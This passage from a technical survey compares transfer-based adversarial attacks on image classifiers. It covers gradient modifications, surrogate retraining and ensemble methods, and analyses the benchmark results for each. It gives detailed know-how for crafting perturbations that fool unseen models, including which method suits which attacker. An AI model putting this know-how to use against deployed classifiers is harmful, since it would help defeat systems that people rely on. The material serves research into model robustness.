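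Small changes to the weights can have large effects. RPA follows FIA but masks patches of various sizes instead of single pixels, and its published average is 59.5%. FMAA keeps FIA's masks but updates the weights during the attack. It averages 48.6%, which fits the argument that fixed weights limit FIA. DANAA replaces NAA's straight path with a curved one and averages 56.6%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the weighting is crucial, though the gaps may partly reflect how well each attack's other settings suit ResNet-50.

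They also attribute BFA's lead to its separate treatment of supporting and opposing features. The benchmark does not test this change separately from BFA's new weights, so either could be responsible. Even BFA trails MEF (77.5%), which uses the ordinary loss, and OPS (91.2%), which combines input transformations.

### From CNNs to transformers

The intermediate features that FIA and ILA damage seem to belong mainly to CNNs. If middle layers are largely shared across architectures, attacking them should also help against transformers. The original FIA experiments could not test this, because all twelve targets were CNNs. In the common benchmark, FIA improves on MI-FGSM by 9.5 points on the three CNNs but by only 1.9 on the four transformers. On ViT, the plainest of the transformers, it does worse than MI-FGSM (12.6% compared with 14.5%). ILA shows the same pattern.

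BFA, by contrast, beats MI-FGSM by 41 points on the CNNs and by 51 on the transformers, so the features of ResNet-50 can guide an attack that works on both. The two kinds of model must therefore share something useful, and FIA may transfer weakly because it gives weight to the wrong features or fails to move the right ones far enough.

Treating transformers as one group also hides large differences between them. P2FA fools Visformer on 86.0% of images and Swin on 83.2%, about as often as Inception-v3 (84.0%), but it fools PiT on 64.9% and ViT on only 43.7%. Visformer contains convolutional layers, and Swin applies attention within small windows, so both process nearby parts of the image together, much as a CNN does. ViT can combine distant patches even in its first layer. The features that ResNet-50 shares with the most other models may be local patterns, which models like ViT rely on less.

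*Enabling Heterogeneous Adversarial Transferability Via Feature Permutation Attacks* (Wu and Luo, 2025) offers some support for this explanation. Its attack rearranges values within some of a CNN's feature maps to imitate connections between distant parts of an image. Across 14 architectures, this raised success by up to 7.68 points on CNNs and 14.57 on vision transformers, though typical gains may be smaller.

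This evidence doesn't establish that the middle is the best place to attack when the target is a transformer. MEF, whose loss uses only ResNet-50's final output, averages 82% on the four transformers, compared with 73.5% for BFA. Changing the surrogate may also help more than changing the layer. Li and colleagues found that transformer surrogates generally gave better results than CNNs for a group of methods that includes ILA, FIA and NAA. Researchers could test the argument directly by running the same attack at each layer of ResNet-50 and comparing the best layer for CNN targets with the best layer for transformers.

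### Choosing the layer

In FIA, the choice of layer k determines how much of the surrogate the attack differentiates through at every step. It recalculates the gradients between the pixels and layer k, and uses fixed weights in place of everything after that layer.

If k is the image itself, the gradient is the same at every step, so each pixel keeps moving in one direction and FIA becomes a one-step attack like FGSM with an averaged gradient. If k is the layer of final scores, the weights are 1 for the correct label and 0 for all others, so FIA becomes an ordinary iterative attack that lowers the correct label's score. Choosing too early a layer therefore replaces most of the network with a crude linear estimate, while choosing too late a layer brings back the overfitting to the surrogate that FIA was meant to avoid.

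Wang, Guo and colleagues tried different layers of Inception-v3 and VGG-16 and found that attacks on other models succeeded most often when they targeted the middle layers. Because there are many middle layers, they picked a few candidates for each surrogate and made the final choice "according to the empirical results". They chose the end of the second of four main stages for ResNet-152 and the third convolution of the third block for VGG-16.

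If those results come from the target models, the attacker has used information that is unavailable in a one-shot attack. With 1,000 images and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so picking the best of four equally good layers would inflate the score by less than two points on average. The larger problem is that some layers are much better than others, and an attacker who cannot query the target has no direct way to find the best one.

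An attacker could choose the layer by testing on a second local model instead of on the target. How well the layer works would then depend on how closely that model resembles the target, and a layer chosen with VGG-16 might work poorly against ViT. TAP avoids choosing a layer by adding up the changes at all of them, though the attacker must still set a weight for each term in its loss.

FIA's masks also need tuning. Wang, Guo and colleagues removed 30% of the pixels when attacking ordinary models and 10% when attacking adversarially trained ones, because the attack succeeded most often at those rates. Removing half the pixels destroyed too much of the image and sharply reduced success against both kinds of model. To choose a rate, an attacker would have to guess whether the target was adversarially trained.

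## Changing the surrogate's gradients and weights

FIA replaces the surrogate's later layers with a fixed set of weights, but an attacker who owns the surrogate can alter any part of it. To find a gradient, the attacker runs a forward pass, which turns the pixels into scores, and then a backward pass, which traces the loss back through the layers to the pixels. Some attacks change only the backward pass, so the network makes the same predictions but the attack follows a different gradient. Others perturb the network at random while the attack runs, or retrain it so that its ordinary gradients transfer better.

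### Favouring the skip connections

ResNet-50 consists mainly of 16 residual blocks in a row. Each block has a residual branch, which processes the features through several layers, and a skip connection, which adds the unprocessed features to the result. If F₁ and F₂ are the branches of two successive blocks, then

$$z_1 = z_0 + F_1(z_0), \qquad z_2 = z_1 + F_2(z_1).$$

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss at z₀ is

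$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_0} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_2}\,(1 + F_2')(1 + F_1') = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_2}\,(1 + F_1' + F_2' + F_2'F_1'),$$

where a prime marks a derivative. (In a real network the derivatives are matrices, and the 1 is the identity matrix.) The four terms are the four routes back through the blocks: along both skip connections, through either branch alone, and through both branches.

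The skip gradient method (SGM), which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Skip Connections Matter*, multiplies each branch's derivative by a decay factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$(1 + \gamma F_2')(1 + \gamma F_1') = 1 + \gamma F_1' + \gamma F_2' + \gamma^2 F_2'F_1'.$$

Suppose each layer has a single feature, with F₁′ = 2, F₂′ = −1.5 and a gradient of 1 at z₂. The ordinary gradient at z₀ is 1 + 2 − 1.5 − 3 = −1.5. With γ = 0.5, it becomes 1 + 1 − 0.75 − 0.75 = 0.5, so the attack moves the feature in the opposite direction. The decay builds up with depth, so with the same γ, the route through all 16 branches of ResNet-50 keeps only 1/65,536 of its weight, while the route along the skip connections keeps all of it.

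Wu and colleagues got the idea from a small test on ResNet-18. When they removed the last two branches from the backward pass, I-FGSM's success on VGG-19 rose from 52.5% to 62.1%. Their main experiments used 5,000 images, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, SGM raised the success of a close relative of I-FGSM from 45.0% to 79.9% on VGG-19 and from 26.6% to 57.2% on Inception-v3. MI-FGSM reached 65.4% and 50.2% on the same two models. SGM needs no extra gradient evaluations.

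The decay factor is also easier to choose than FIA's layer. The best value depended mainly on the surrogate (0.2 for ResNets and 0.5 for DenseNets), so an attacker can find it by testing on a second local model. For example, the value that worked best for attacks from DenseNet-201 on VGG-19 also worked best on a much deeper target.

Wu and colleagues believe that skip connections carry low-level information that more models share. They found that, within a family of networks, surrogates with more skip connections usually produced more transferable images, but those surrogates were also deeper. The number of skip connections can't be the only factor, because the pattern can fail across families. With SGM, ResNet-34 fooled Inception-v3 more often than ResNet-50 did (43.4% compared with 36.7%).

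### Gradients through inactive units

Another way to change the backward pass is to alter how it treats the ReLU, a function that CNNs apply between layers. The ReLU leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. Its derivative is 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one, so no gradient passes back through a unit with a negative input.

In *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Guo, Li and Chen (2020) tested Goodfellow and colleagues' idea that adversarial examples transfer because networks behave almost linearly. They removed the ReLUs, which zero some gradients, from the later part of a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. This lowered the network's accuracy but raised I-FGSM's success rate on another CNN from 64.3% to 76.7%. Retraining the altered network raised the success rate to a peak of 91.4%, but further training then reduced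 it.

Their attack, linear backpropagation (LinBP), reached 91.6% without retraining. It keeps the ReLUs in the forward pass, so the network stays accurate, but treats the derivative of the later ones as 1 in the backward pass. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) points out that the two passes then belong to different functions. LinBP therefore no longer follows the gradient of the surrogate's loss, although it still fooled its surrogate every time in the main experiments.

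In a residual block, ignoring the ReLU makes the branch's derivative larger relative to the skip connection, the opposite of SGM's effect. LinBP therefore scales the branch's derivative back to its usual length, and an attacker can then apply SGM's decay as well. Guo, Li and Chen tested these methods on five other CNNs, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of about 8/255. The average success rate was 22.2% for I-FGSM, 32.0% with SGM, 46.2% with LinBP and 52.0% with both.

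The backward propagation attack (BPA) is less extreme. Wang, Tong and He (2023) proposed it in *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*. In place of the ReLU's derivative, BPA uses that of a smooth function called SiLU:

$$\sigma(z)\,\big(1 + z\,(1 - \sigma(z))\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The three rules multiply the incoming gradient by the following amounts.

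| Input to the ReLU | Ordinary gradient | LinBP | BPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.09 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| −5 | 0 | 1 | −0.03 |

BPA passes some gradient through units just below the activation threshold and almost none through units far below it, while LinBP treats both the same.

BPA also changes the backward pass of max-pooling, which shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small window. The ordinary backward pass sends the whole gradient to that value. BPA divides it among all the values in the window in proportion to e^{tz}, where z is the value and t = 10 for ResNet-50. If a window contains 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the largest value gets about 73% of the gradient and the next largest about 27%.

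Wang, Tong and He tested the two changes separately and together on a ResNet-50 surrogate, using MI-FGSM, a budget of 8/255 and nine target CNNs. The average success rate was 26.9% with the ordinary gradient, 40.1% with the new ReLU rule, 34.4% with the new pooling rule and 47.0% with both. ResNet-50 has only one max-pooling layer, but changing its gradient rule helped about as much as applying SGM throughout the network (34.8%).

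The paper argues that these gains arise because ReLU and max-pooling cut off part of the gradient, making it less relevant to the loss. In support, the researchers found that transfer fell when they randomly set more of the gradient to zero and rose when they replaced some of the zeros with ones. But the original zeros are correct, since a tiny change to an inactive unit's input doesn't affect the surrogate's output. BPA more likely helps by smoothing the gradient. A unit that is barely inactive on one image may be active on a slightly different image or in a slightly different model, and BPA lets it contribute to the gradient while it is still inactive.

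If so, BPA should add less to attacks that already average over changed images, and the paper's results fit this. BPA raised average success by 20.2 points when added to MI-FGSM, but by only 12.3 points with VMI-FGSM, which samples neighbouring images, and 13.1 points with SSM, which samples changes in frequency.

### Cutting gradients through attention

BPA does not carry over directly to transformers, which generally lack ReLU and max-pooling layers. Attacks with a transformer surrogate change the gradient through attention instead. An attention layer calculates a value for each patch of the image and a set of weights that determine how much each patch contributes to the output. If Z holds the patches' features, the output is

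$$Z' = A(Z)\,V(Z),$$

where A contains the attention weights and V the values. Changing a patch therefore affects the output both through its value and through the weights.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, introduce Pay No Attention (PNA). This attack calculates the attention weights A as usual in the forward pass but treats them as constant in the backward pass, so the gradient leaves out the effect of changes in attention. Suppose two patches have values 2 and −1 and weights 0.7 and 0.3. Raising the first value increases the output at a rate of 0.7. If the same change also shifts attention from the first patch to the second at a rate of 0.1, that shift lowers the output at a rate of 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3. The full gradient is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while PNA uses 0.7.

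Wei and colleagues tested PNA on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer with 12 attention layers. They divided the layers into three groups and tried all eight combinations of keeping and cutting the attention gradients. The attack's success rate on other transformers fell as they kept more of these gradients. Cutting all of them raised it to 42.5%, from a baseline that the paper gives as 29.9% in one place and 27.0% in another. The researchers suggest that the pattern of attention is specific to each model, and that PNA forces the perturbation to work through the patches' features.

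They combined PNA with PatchOut, which perturbs 130 randomly chosen patches of the image's 196 at each step, and with a term that favours larger perturbations. Adding all three to MI-FGSM raised average success from 49.1% to 59.7% on other transformers and from 35.6% to 48.8% on ordinary CNNs. SGM also works on transformers, because they have skip connections too. It reached 52.3% on transformers alone and 63.5% with the three additions.

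*Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization* (2023) introduced TGR, which keeps the attention gradients but makes them less variable. A transformer represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token, and one token with an extreme gradient can dominate the calculation in every earlier layer. TGR scales down the gradients inside each block and sets the most extreme ones to zero. According to *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* (2024), it does this in the attention calculation, the layers that prepare its inputs, and the ordinary layers that follow.

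Wang and colleagues used ViT as the surrogate for these attacks in the common benchmark. PNA with PatchOut averages 53.6% and TGR averages 61.7%. If ViT itself is excluded from the targets, the averages fall to 50.1% for PNA with PatchOut and 58.6% for TGR. These averages are not directly comparable with those for ResNet-50 surrogates, because here ResNet-50 is one of the targets.

TGR succeeds about equally often on the four CNNs (68.9%) and the three other transformers (68.5%), whereas attacks using ResNet-50 surrogates usually do much better on CNNs than on transformers. The benchmark has no result for plain MI-FGSM with a ViT surrogate, so it is hard to tell how much of TGR's success comes from the attack and how much from the surrogate. Wei and colleagues measured 49.1% for MI-FGSM, which suggests that the surrogate accounts for a good part of TGR's success.

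### Random copies of one network

An attacker can try to stop the perturbation from depending on any single version of the surrogate, instead of choosing a better gradient. *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks* (2018) does this with dropout. Dropout sets randomly chosen features to zero, and programmers normally use it during training to reduce overfitting. A ghost network is a trained network with dropout inserted in every block, and each random draw gives a different ghost. In a ResNet, the attack can instead multiply each skip connection by a random number close to 1. Both methods produce as many networks as the attacker wants without further training.

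The ghosts remain similar because they all share the original weights. Each detects the same features as the original network, with slightly different strengths. Larger random changes would make them more varied but less accurate, and an inaccurate network's gradients are a poor guide to the target's.

The two-block example shows why many ghosts can add little to one network. If r₁ and r₂ multiply the skip connections and the branches' derivatives stay the same, the gradient is (r₂ − 1.5)(r₁ + 2). When both factors lie between 0.78 and 1.22, this ranges from −2.32 to −0.78, so every ghost's gradient has the same sign as the original network's. If the factors are also independent and average 1, the average gradient is −1.5, the same as the original, whereas SGM changed the gradient to 0.5. In a real network, the random factors also change which ReLUs are active, so the average would not match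 exactly.

In the common benchmark, ghost networks average 43.9%, and Wang and colleagues blame the limited diversity of the copies. In a targeted attack from ResNet-50, however, Qin and colleagues found that randomly scaled skip connections raised success from 62.8% to 80.7% on VGG-16 and from 10.9% to 24.9% on Inception-v3. Targeted attacks take hundreds of steps, which may let them benefit from many small variations. To increase variety, later methods sample several models from one training run.

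### Slightly robust surrogates

Retraining can change which features the surrogate uses, so it can alter the gradients more deeply than random scaling does. One way to retrain the surrogate is adversarial training, which is normally used as a defence. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) found that training a surrogate to resist only very small perturbations made its targeted adversarial examples transfer much better than those from a standard surrogate, even when the transfer was from CNNs to transformers.

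Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explained the advantage of slight robustness as a compromise between smoothness and gradient similarity. Adversarial training makes the surrogate smoother, so its gradient is a more reliable guide to nearby images, but it also makes the gradient less similar to those of ordinary targets. They conjecture that the similarity falls because the surrogate learns from perturbed images, whose distribution differs from that of the clean images used to train the targets.

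The simple model used earlier for image transformations shows how this could favour a middle level of robustness. Let the part of the gradient shared by surrogate and target have length 1, the surrogate's noise have length s, and the change from robust training have length b. If the three are perpendicular, the alignment is 1/√(1 + s² + b²). Suppose a standard surrogate has s = 2 and b = 0, a slightly robust one has s = 0.8 and b = 0.5, and a strongly robust one has s = 0.3 and b = 2. Their alignments are 0.45, 0.73 and 0.44. The strongly robust surrogate has the least noise, but robust training has moved its gradient too far from that of an ordinary target.

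Crawford and colleagues found that the quirks of a single network matter mostly at very small budgets, which suggests why a little robustness might be so useful. A surrogate that resists small perturbations may lose many of its quirks but keep most of the fragile features it shares with other models. A strongly robust surrogate must also lose many of these shared features, even though ordinary targets still rely on them.

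Jiang and Chen showed with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that the gain can be large for untargeted attacks too. But one of their adversarially trained models had a gradient as noisy as an ordinary model's, so more adversarial training does not always produce a smoother surrogate.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues recommend improving smoothness and similarity together. One of their combinations penalizes large input gradients during training and uses sharpness-aware minimization, which reduced the share of network-specific perturbations in Crawford and colleagues' experiment. Neither technique trains on adversarial images, so the surrogate can become smoother without learning from a different distribution.

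### Retraining for transfer

The distribution relevant attack (DRA) retrains the surrogate with a different goal: its gradient should show how to make an image less typical of its category. In outline, DRA adjusts the weights θ to minimize

$$L(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y\,|\,x) - \nabla_x \log p(x\,|\,y)\big\|^2.$$

The first term keeps the surrogate accurate. In the second, p_θ(y|x) is the probability the surrogate gives the correct label, and p(x|y) describes how common an image is among real images with that label. The gradient of log p(x|y) points toward images more typical of the label. If the surrogate's gradient matches it, an attack that lowers the probability of the correct label also moves the image away from real images with that label.

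This goal depends on the data rather than on any one classifier, which could explain why DRA's images transfer. Classifiers learn mostly from typical images and may be less reliable on unusual ones, though an unusual image does not always get the wrong label. The true data distribution is unknown, so DRA has to estimate its gradient from images. An attacker without suitable training data would first need to find or make a substitute set.

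According to Wang and colleagues, adversarial weight tuning (AWT) adjusts the surrogate's weights using adversarial images to make the surrogate smoother and find flatter maxima of the loss. MEF and the other flatness attacks keep the surrogate fixed and look for an image in a flat region of the loss, while AWT can also change the surrogate to flatten the region.

*Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates such changes without retraining. Its attack, CORTA, looks for a perturbation that would still work if the surrogate's weights were slightly different. If the weights change by Δ, the output scores change by approximately JΔ, where J is the matrix of each score's rate of change with respect to each weight. The length of this change is at most ‖J‖ × ‖Δ‖, where ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of J's squared entries.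 CORTA penalizes ‖J‖², so it favours images whose scores depend little on the weights. It also mixes clean and adversarial features at random inside the network, much as ILPD does with a fixed proportion, to imitate differences between models' features.

CORTA's main reported result is a gain of 19.1 percentage points over the best earlier method, using only one surrogate. According to an alternative abstract of the paper, Li and colleagues measured this gain on a single pairing, from ResNet-18 to a Swin transformer, using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. On ImageNet, they also report better results than earlier attacks, but the gain may be smaller. The common benchmark leaves out CORTA, so it is unclear how it compares with the other attacks.

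### Benchmark results with a ResNet-50 surrogate

All the attacks start from ResNet-50, though AWT and DRA then change its weights. Their average success rates (%) in the common benchmark are below.

| Attack | Change to the surrogate | Three CNNs | Four transformers | Five defences | Published average | Average without ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | None | 49.6 | 22.8 | 31.5 | 38.3 | 33.1 |
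| Ghost networks | Random | 66.5 | 24.7 | 34.5 | 43.9 | 39.2 |
| SGM | Backward pass | 64.9 | 33.9 | 34.9 | 46.5 | 42.1 |
| LinBP | Backward pass | 72.1 | 30.7 | 33.2 | 46.6 | 42.1 |
| BPA | Backward pass | 92.1 | 58.0 | 51.9 | 66.5 | 64.0 |
| AWT | Weights | 89.5 | 74.5 | 60.5 | 74.4 | 72.4 |
| DRA | Weights | 96.5 | 82.0 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 85.8 |

Ghost networks appear in a table of attacks that use four CNNs at once. But they fool VGG-16, one of those four, on only 77.4% of images, while simply attacking all four fools it every time. Wang and colleagues therefore probably made the ghosts from ResNet-50 alone. The ghosts' success rate on Swin is also surprisingly low, at 9.9% compared with 28.1% for MI-FGSM, which lowers their average on transformers.

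The BPA paper's experiments rank MI-FGSM, ghost networks, SGM, LinBP and BPA in the same order, with half the budget and mostly different targets. This makes the ranking more credible, although the two studies share a lead author. SGM and LinBP have the same average across the twelve targets, but LinBP does better on CNNs and SGM does better on transformers.

AWT does slightly worse than BPA on CNNs but 16.5 points better on transformers. Changing the backward pass leaves ResNet-50's features as they are, while changing the weights can make the network rely on features that transformers share. Changing the weights isn't necessary for an attack to transfer well to transformers, though, since MEF also averages about 82% on them with an unaltered ResNet-50.

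Retraining does not guarantee better transfer either. MTA trains a new surrogate so that attacks on it will fool existing models, yet it averages only 47.0%, about the same as SGM. The training goal seems to matter more than retraining itself. LLTA reaches 68.7% without retraining the network's weights. It learns SGM's decay factors instead of fixing them and also resizes the image at random.

DRA has a lower average than OPS (91.2%), but after retraining the surrogate once, it can use ordinary MI-FGSM, which needs only ten gradients per image instead of the hundreds that OPS calculates. An attacker with suitable training data and many images to alter may therefore prefer DRA, while OPS suits an attacker who has only a pretrained model and a few images.

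## Attacking several surrogates at once

DRA and OPS both get their results from a single ResNet-50, but an attacker can download many trained classifiers and attack several together. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) proposed making one image that fools a group, or ensemble, of surrogates, and tried such images on Clarifai, a commercial image classifier. A perturbation that fools several different models probably doesn't depend on the quirks of any one of them.

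Dong and colleagues measured the benefit for untargeted attacks by taking four CNNs, keeping one as the target and running MI-FGSM on the other three together. Depending on the target, the attack succeeded on 69.6% to 87.9% of images, 18 to 22 percentage points more than with the best single surrogate.

### Averaging probabilities, logits or losses

A classifier first calculates a raw score, called a logit, for each category. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, and the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability. An attacker with K surrogates can combine them at any of these three stages:

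$$L_{prob} = -\log \sum_k w_k\, p_k, \qquad L_{logit} = -\log\, \mathrm{softmax}_y\Big(\sum_k w_k\, l_k\Big), \qquad L_{loss} = -\sum_k w_k \log p_k.$$

Here p_k is the probability that model k assigns to the correct label y, l_k is its list of logits, and the weights w_k sum to 1. Liu and colleagues averaged the probabilities in 2016, and Dong and colleagues added the other two options. Most attacks give every model the same weight, 1/K.

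Suppose model A gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and model B, which the attack has already fooled, gives it 0.01. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.455, which corresponds to a loss of 0.79. Averaging the two models' separate losses, 0.11 and 4.61, gives a loss of 2.36.

The size of the combined loss matters less than which model most influences its gradient. The table uses two classes for simplicity and shows how fast each combined loss rises as the correct class's logit falls relative to the other in each model.

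| What the attack averages | Combined loss | Influence of A | Influence of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.79 | 0.099 | 0.011 |
| Logits | 1.46 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Losses | 2.36 | 0.050 | 0.495 |

Loss averaging gives B, the model the attack has already fooled, about ten times as much influence as A. Probability averaging gives A nine times as much influence as B, which seems better in this case. However, if A gave the correct label a probability of 0.999, the gradient through its softmax would be so small that B would have ten times as much influence as A under probability averaging too. Logit averaging avoids the separate softmax functions and gives both models' logits equal weight, but a model whose logits vary over a wider range can dominate the gradient.

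This may explain why Dong and colleagues got the best results by averaging logits. MI-FGSM's mean success rate across the four held-out CNNs was 78.8% with averaged logits, 75.4% with averaged probabilities and 72.6% with averaged losses.

### Why variety matters

Liu and colleagues (2016) found that the gradients of different ImageNet models are almost perpendicular, and took this as evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of transfer. But nearly perpendicular gradients can still have enough in common to help an attack. If the signs of two gradients agree at 55% of pixel values, the cosine similarity of those signs is only 0.10, but as the earlier example showed, that is enough to change the target's score substantially.

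A simple model shows what averaging adds. Suppose every model's gradient consists of a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 3, all perpendicular to one another. The cosine similarity between any two models is then 0.10. Averaging K surrogates shrinks the private part to 3/√K, so the alignment with an unseen target becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{10\,(1 + 9/K)}}.$$

This is 0.10 for one surrogate, 0.18 for four and 0.30 for 64. It cannot exceed 0.32, because the target has a component that the surrogates don't share.

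Now suppose that the surrogates are all CNNs and the target is a transformer. If a component of length 2 in each surrogate's private part is common to all CNNs, averaging cannot remove it. Even an unlimited number of CNNs would then reach an alignment of only 0.14, less than four unrelated models would reach. Real gradients are partly consistent with this. Chen, Yin and colleagues found that models with similar architectures have more similar gradients, and that CNN and transformer gradients differ greatly (*An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, 2023).

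### Handling disagreement between surrogates

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, argue that plain averaging overfits to the ensemble because it ignores how much the gradients differ. Their attack, SVRE, first calculates the ensemble's gradient g at the current image x_t. It then runs an inner loop on a trial copy x̃ of the image. Each inner step picks one surrogate k at random and uses

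$$\nabla L_k(\tilde{x}) - \big(\nabla L_k(x_t) - g\big).$$

The term in brackets is how much model k's gradient differed from the ensemble average at the start of the loop. Suppose that two models have gradients of 3 and −1 at some pixel, with an average of 1. A few inner steps later, the gradients are 2.5 and −1.2. SVRE corrects these to 2.5 − (3 − 1) = 0.5 and −1.2 − (−1 − 1) = 0.8. Both are positive, so the direction no longer depends on which model the attack picked.

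After the inner loop, SVRE returns to x_t and takes one real step along the accumulated gradients. The loop therefore works like a longer version of NI-FGSM's look-ahead. Xiong and colleagues use four inner steps per surrogate, so an ensemble of four needs at least 20 gradient evaluations, rather than four, for each real step.

Chen and colleagues' attack, AdaEA, changes the weights instead. At every step it makes one trial image from each surrogate's own gradient and tests it on all the surrogates. If s_{k,i} is the loss of model k on the image made with model i, then model i gets the score

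$$\rho_i = \frac{\beta}{K-1}\sum_{k \ne i} \frac{s_{k,i}}{s_{k,k}},$$

and a softmax turns the scores into weights. Suppose A's trial image gives B a loss 80% as high as B's own trial image does, while B's gives A only 50%. With the default β = 10, the scores are 8 and 5, and the weights are 95% and 5%. AdaEA also compares the surrogates' gradients at each pixel and leaves the pixel alone for that step if they point in strongly conflicting directions.

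AdaEA gives more weight to models that resemble the rest of the ensemble. In an ensemble of three CNNs and one transformer, it could give the transformer very little weight, even though the transformer would be the most useful surrogate if the target were also a transformer.

The common weakness attack (CWA), from *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023), looks for an image that is close to a good solution for every surrogate. In its targeted form, it minimizes an approximation of the average loss:

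$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\Big[L(f_k(q_k), y) + \tfrac12 (x - q_k)^{\top} H_k (x - q_k)\Big].$$

Here y is the chosen label, q_k is the image nearest to x at which model k's loss reaches a minimum, and H_k gives the curvature there. As in the earlier comparison of flat and sharp maxima, the second term grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance between x and q_k, so it is small if the minima are flat or lie close together. CWA uses sharpness-aware minimization to find flatter regions and a second procedure to bring the surrogates' gradients closer in direction. A proof in the paper links closeness among the surrogates' minima to closeness among those of unseen models, but it assumes that the minima follow a Gaussian distribution.

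Tang (2024), in *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability*, argues against making surrogates agree. According to Tang, earlier methods that reduce disagreement work well when the surrogates and the target are all CNNs, but their success falls sharply when the target is a transformer or the ensemble mixes CNNs and transformers. In Tang's attack, SMER, each surrogate contributes its own perturbation, and reinforcement learning adjusts the ensemble weights.

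### Several models from one training run

An attacker with only one suitable network can turn it into an ensemble by training it a little further. Large geometric vicinity (LGV) does this with a high learning rate, so the weights keep moving between different workable solutions instead of settling on one. LGV uses several of these versions as surrogates and attacks them one after another in random order, so each attack step needs only one gradient.

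The More Bayesian Attack (MBA) starts from the idea that many sets of weights would explain the training data about equally well. The Bayesian posterior, written p(θ|D), describes how plausible each set of weights θ is given the data D. MBA approximates this distribution in a single run of fine-tuning, draws several models from it, and maximizes their average loss:

$$\max_{\|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta|D)}\big[L(f_\theta(x^{adv}), y)\big].$$

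Ghost networks also turn one model into many, but they disturb its features at random, with no check that the resulting models still fit the data. Fine-tuning can change many weights together while keeping each model accurate, so the copies can differ more.

### Do adaptive weights beat equal weights?

Wang and colleagues ran these attacks in the common benchmark and concluded that SVRE, AdaEA, CWA and SMER, which adjust the weight given to each surrogate or regularize the gradients, outperform equal weighting.

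The benchmark's ensemble consists of ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. The published average also includes these four models, and equal weighting fools each of them on more than 99% of images. The table therefore includes a separate average over the other nine models. Success rates are in per cent.

| Attack | Surrogates | Four transformers | Five defences | Average of these nine | Published average |
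|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | ResNet-50 | 22.8 | 31.5 | 27.7 | 38.3 |
| Equal weights | Four CNNs | 54.4 | 50.4 | 52.2 | 66.8 |
| SVRE | Four CNNs | 54.2 | 49.2 | 51.4 | 66.2 |
| AdaEA | Four CNNs | 54.1 | 51.5 | 52.6 | 67.1 |
| SMER | Four CNNs | 55.3 | 48.7 | 51.7 | 65.3 |
| CWA | Four CNNs | 39.7 | 46.0 | 43.2 | 59.7 |
| LGV | Probably ResNet-50 | 44.6 | 44.1 | 44.4 | 58.8 |
| MBA | Probably ResNet-50 | 71.0 | 56.6 | 63.0 | 74.1 |

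Wang and colleagues state in their caption that every attack in this table used the four CNNs, but their results and descriptions suggest that LGV and MBA, like ghost networks, did not. LGV fools Inception-v3 on only 80.6% of images, which would be surprisingly low if Inception-v3 were one of its surrogates. MBA scores above 96% on all four CNNs, so its scores don't show whether it used them all, but Wang and colleagues describe it as sampling variations of a single surrogate. Both attacks also do worse against the NRP defence (67.2% for LGV and 82.3% for MBA) than the five attacks that clearly use four CNNs, which score between 90.7% and 96.0%.

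The results do not support the claim about equal weights. SVRE, SMER and CWA all score lower than equal weighting, and AdaEA leads by only 0.4 points across the nine models. Most of that lead comes from the HGD denoiser, and AdaEA does slightly worse than equal weighting on three of the four transformers. With 1,000 images, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Adaptive weighting may still help in other conditions. Chen and colleagues designed AdaEA for ensembles that mix CNNs and transformers, and tested it with two of each. They reported that it beat SVRE by more than 15 points on CIFAR-10. Their attack used I-FGSM, while the benchmark uses MI-FGSM, whose momentum may reduce some of the conflict between surrogates. A fairer test of AdaEA would run both weighting schemes on a mixed ensemble and keep the benchmark's other settings.

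Using four surrogates instead of one nearly doubles MI-FGSM's success rate on the nine models, from 27.7% to 52.2%. If MBA did start from ResNet-50 alone, it gains more by varying that one network than MI-FGSM does by adding three. DRA does better than both, averaging 82.2% on the same nine models with one retrained ResNet-50. An attacker could combine a stronger attack with a larger ensemble, but Wang and colleagues did not test combinations from different families.

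### How success grows with the number of surrogates

Most studies have used only a few surrogates. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, collected 64 classifiers from public libraries, including many kinds of CNN and transformer, and attacked random selections of 1 to 64. Their main experiment was a targeted attack on seven other models, using 100 images, five chosen labels and a budget of 8/255. It ran 40 steps of CWA with SSM's random changes to the image's frequencies. The success rate S roughly followed

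$$S = a \log T + C,$$

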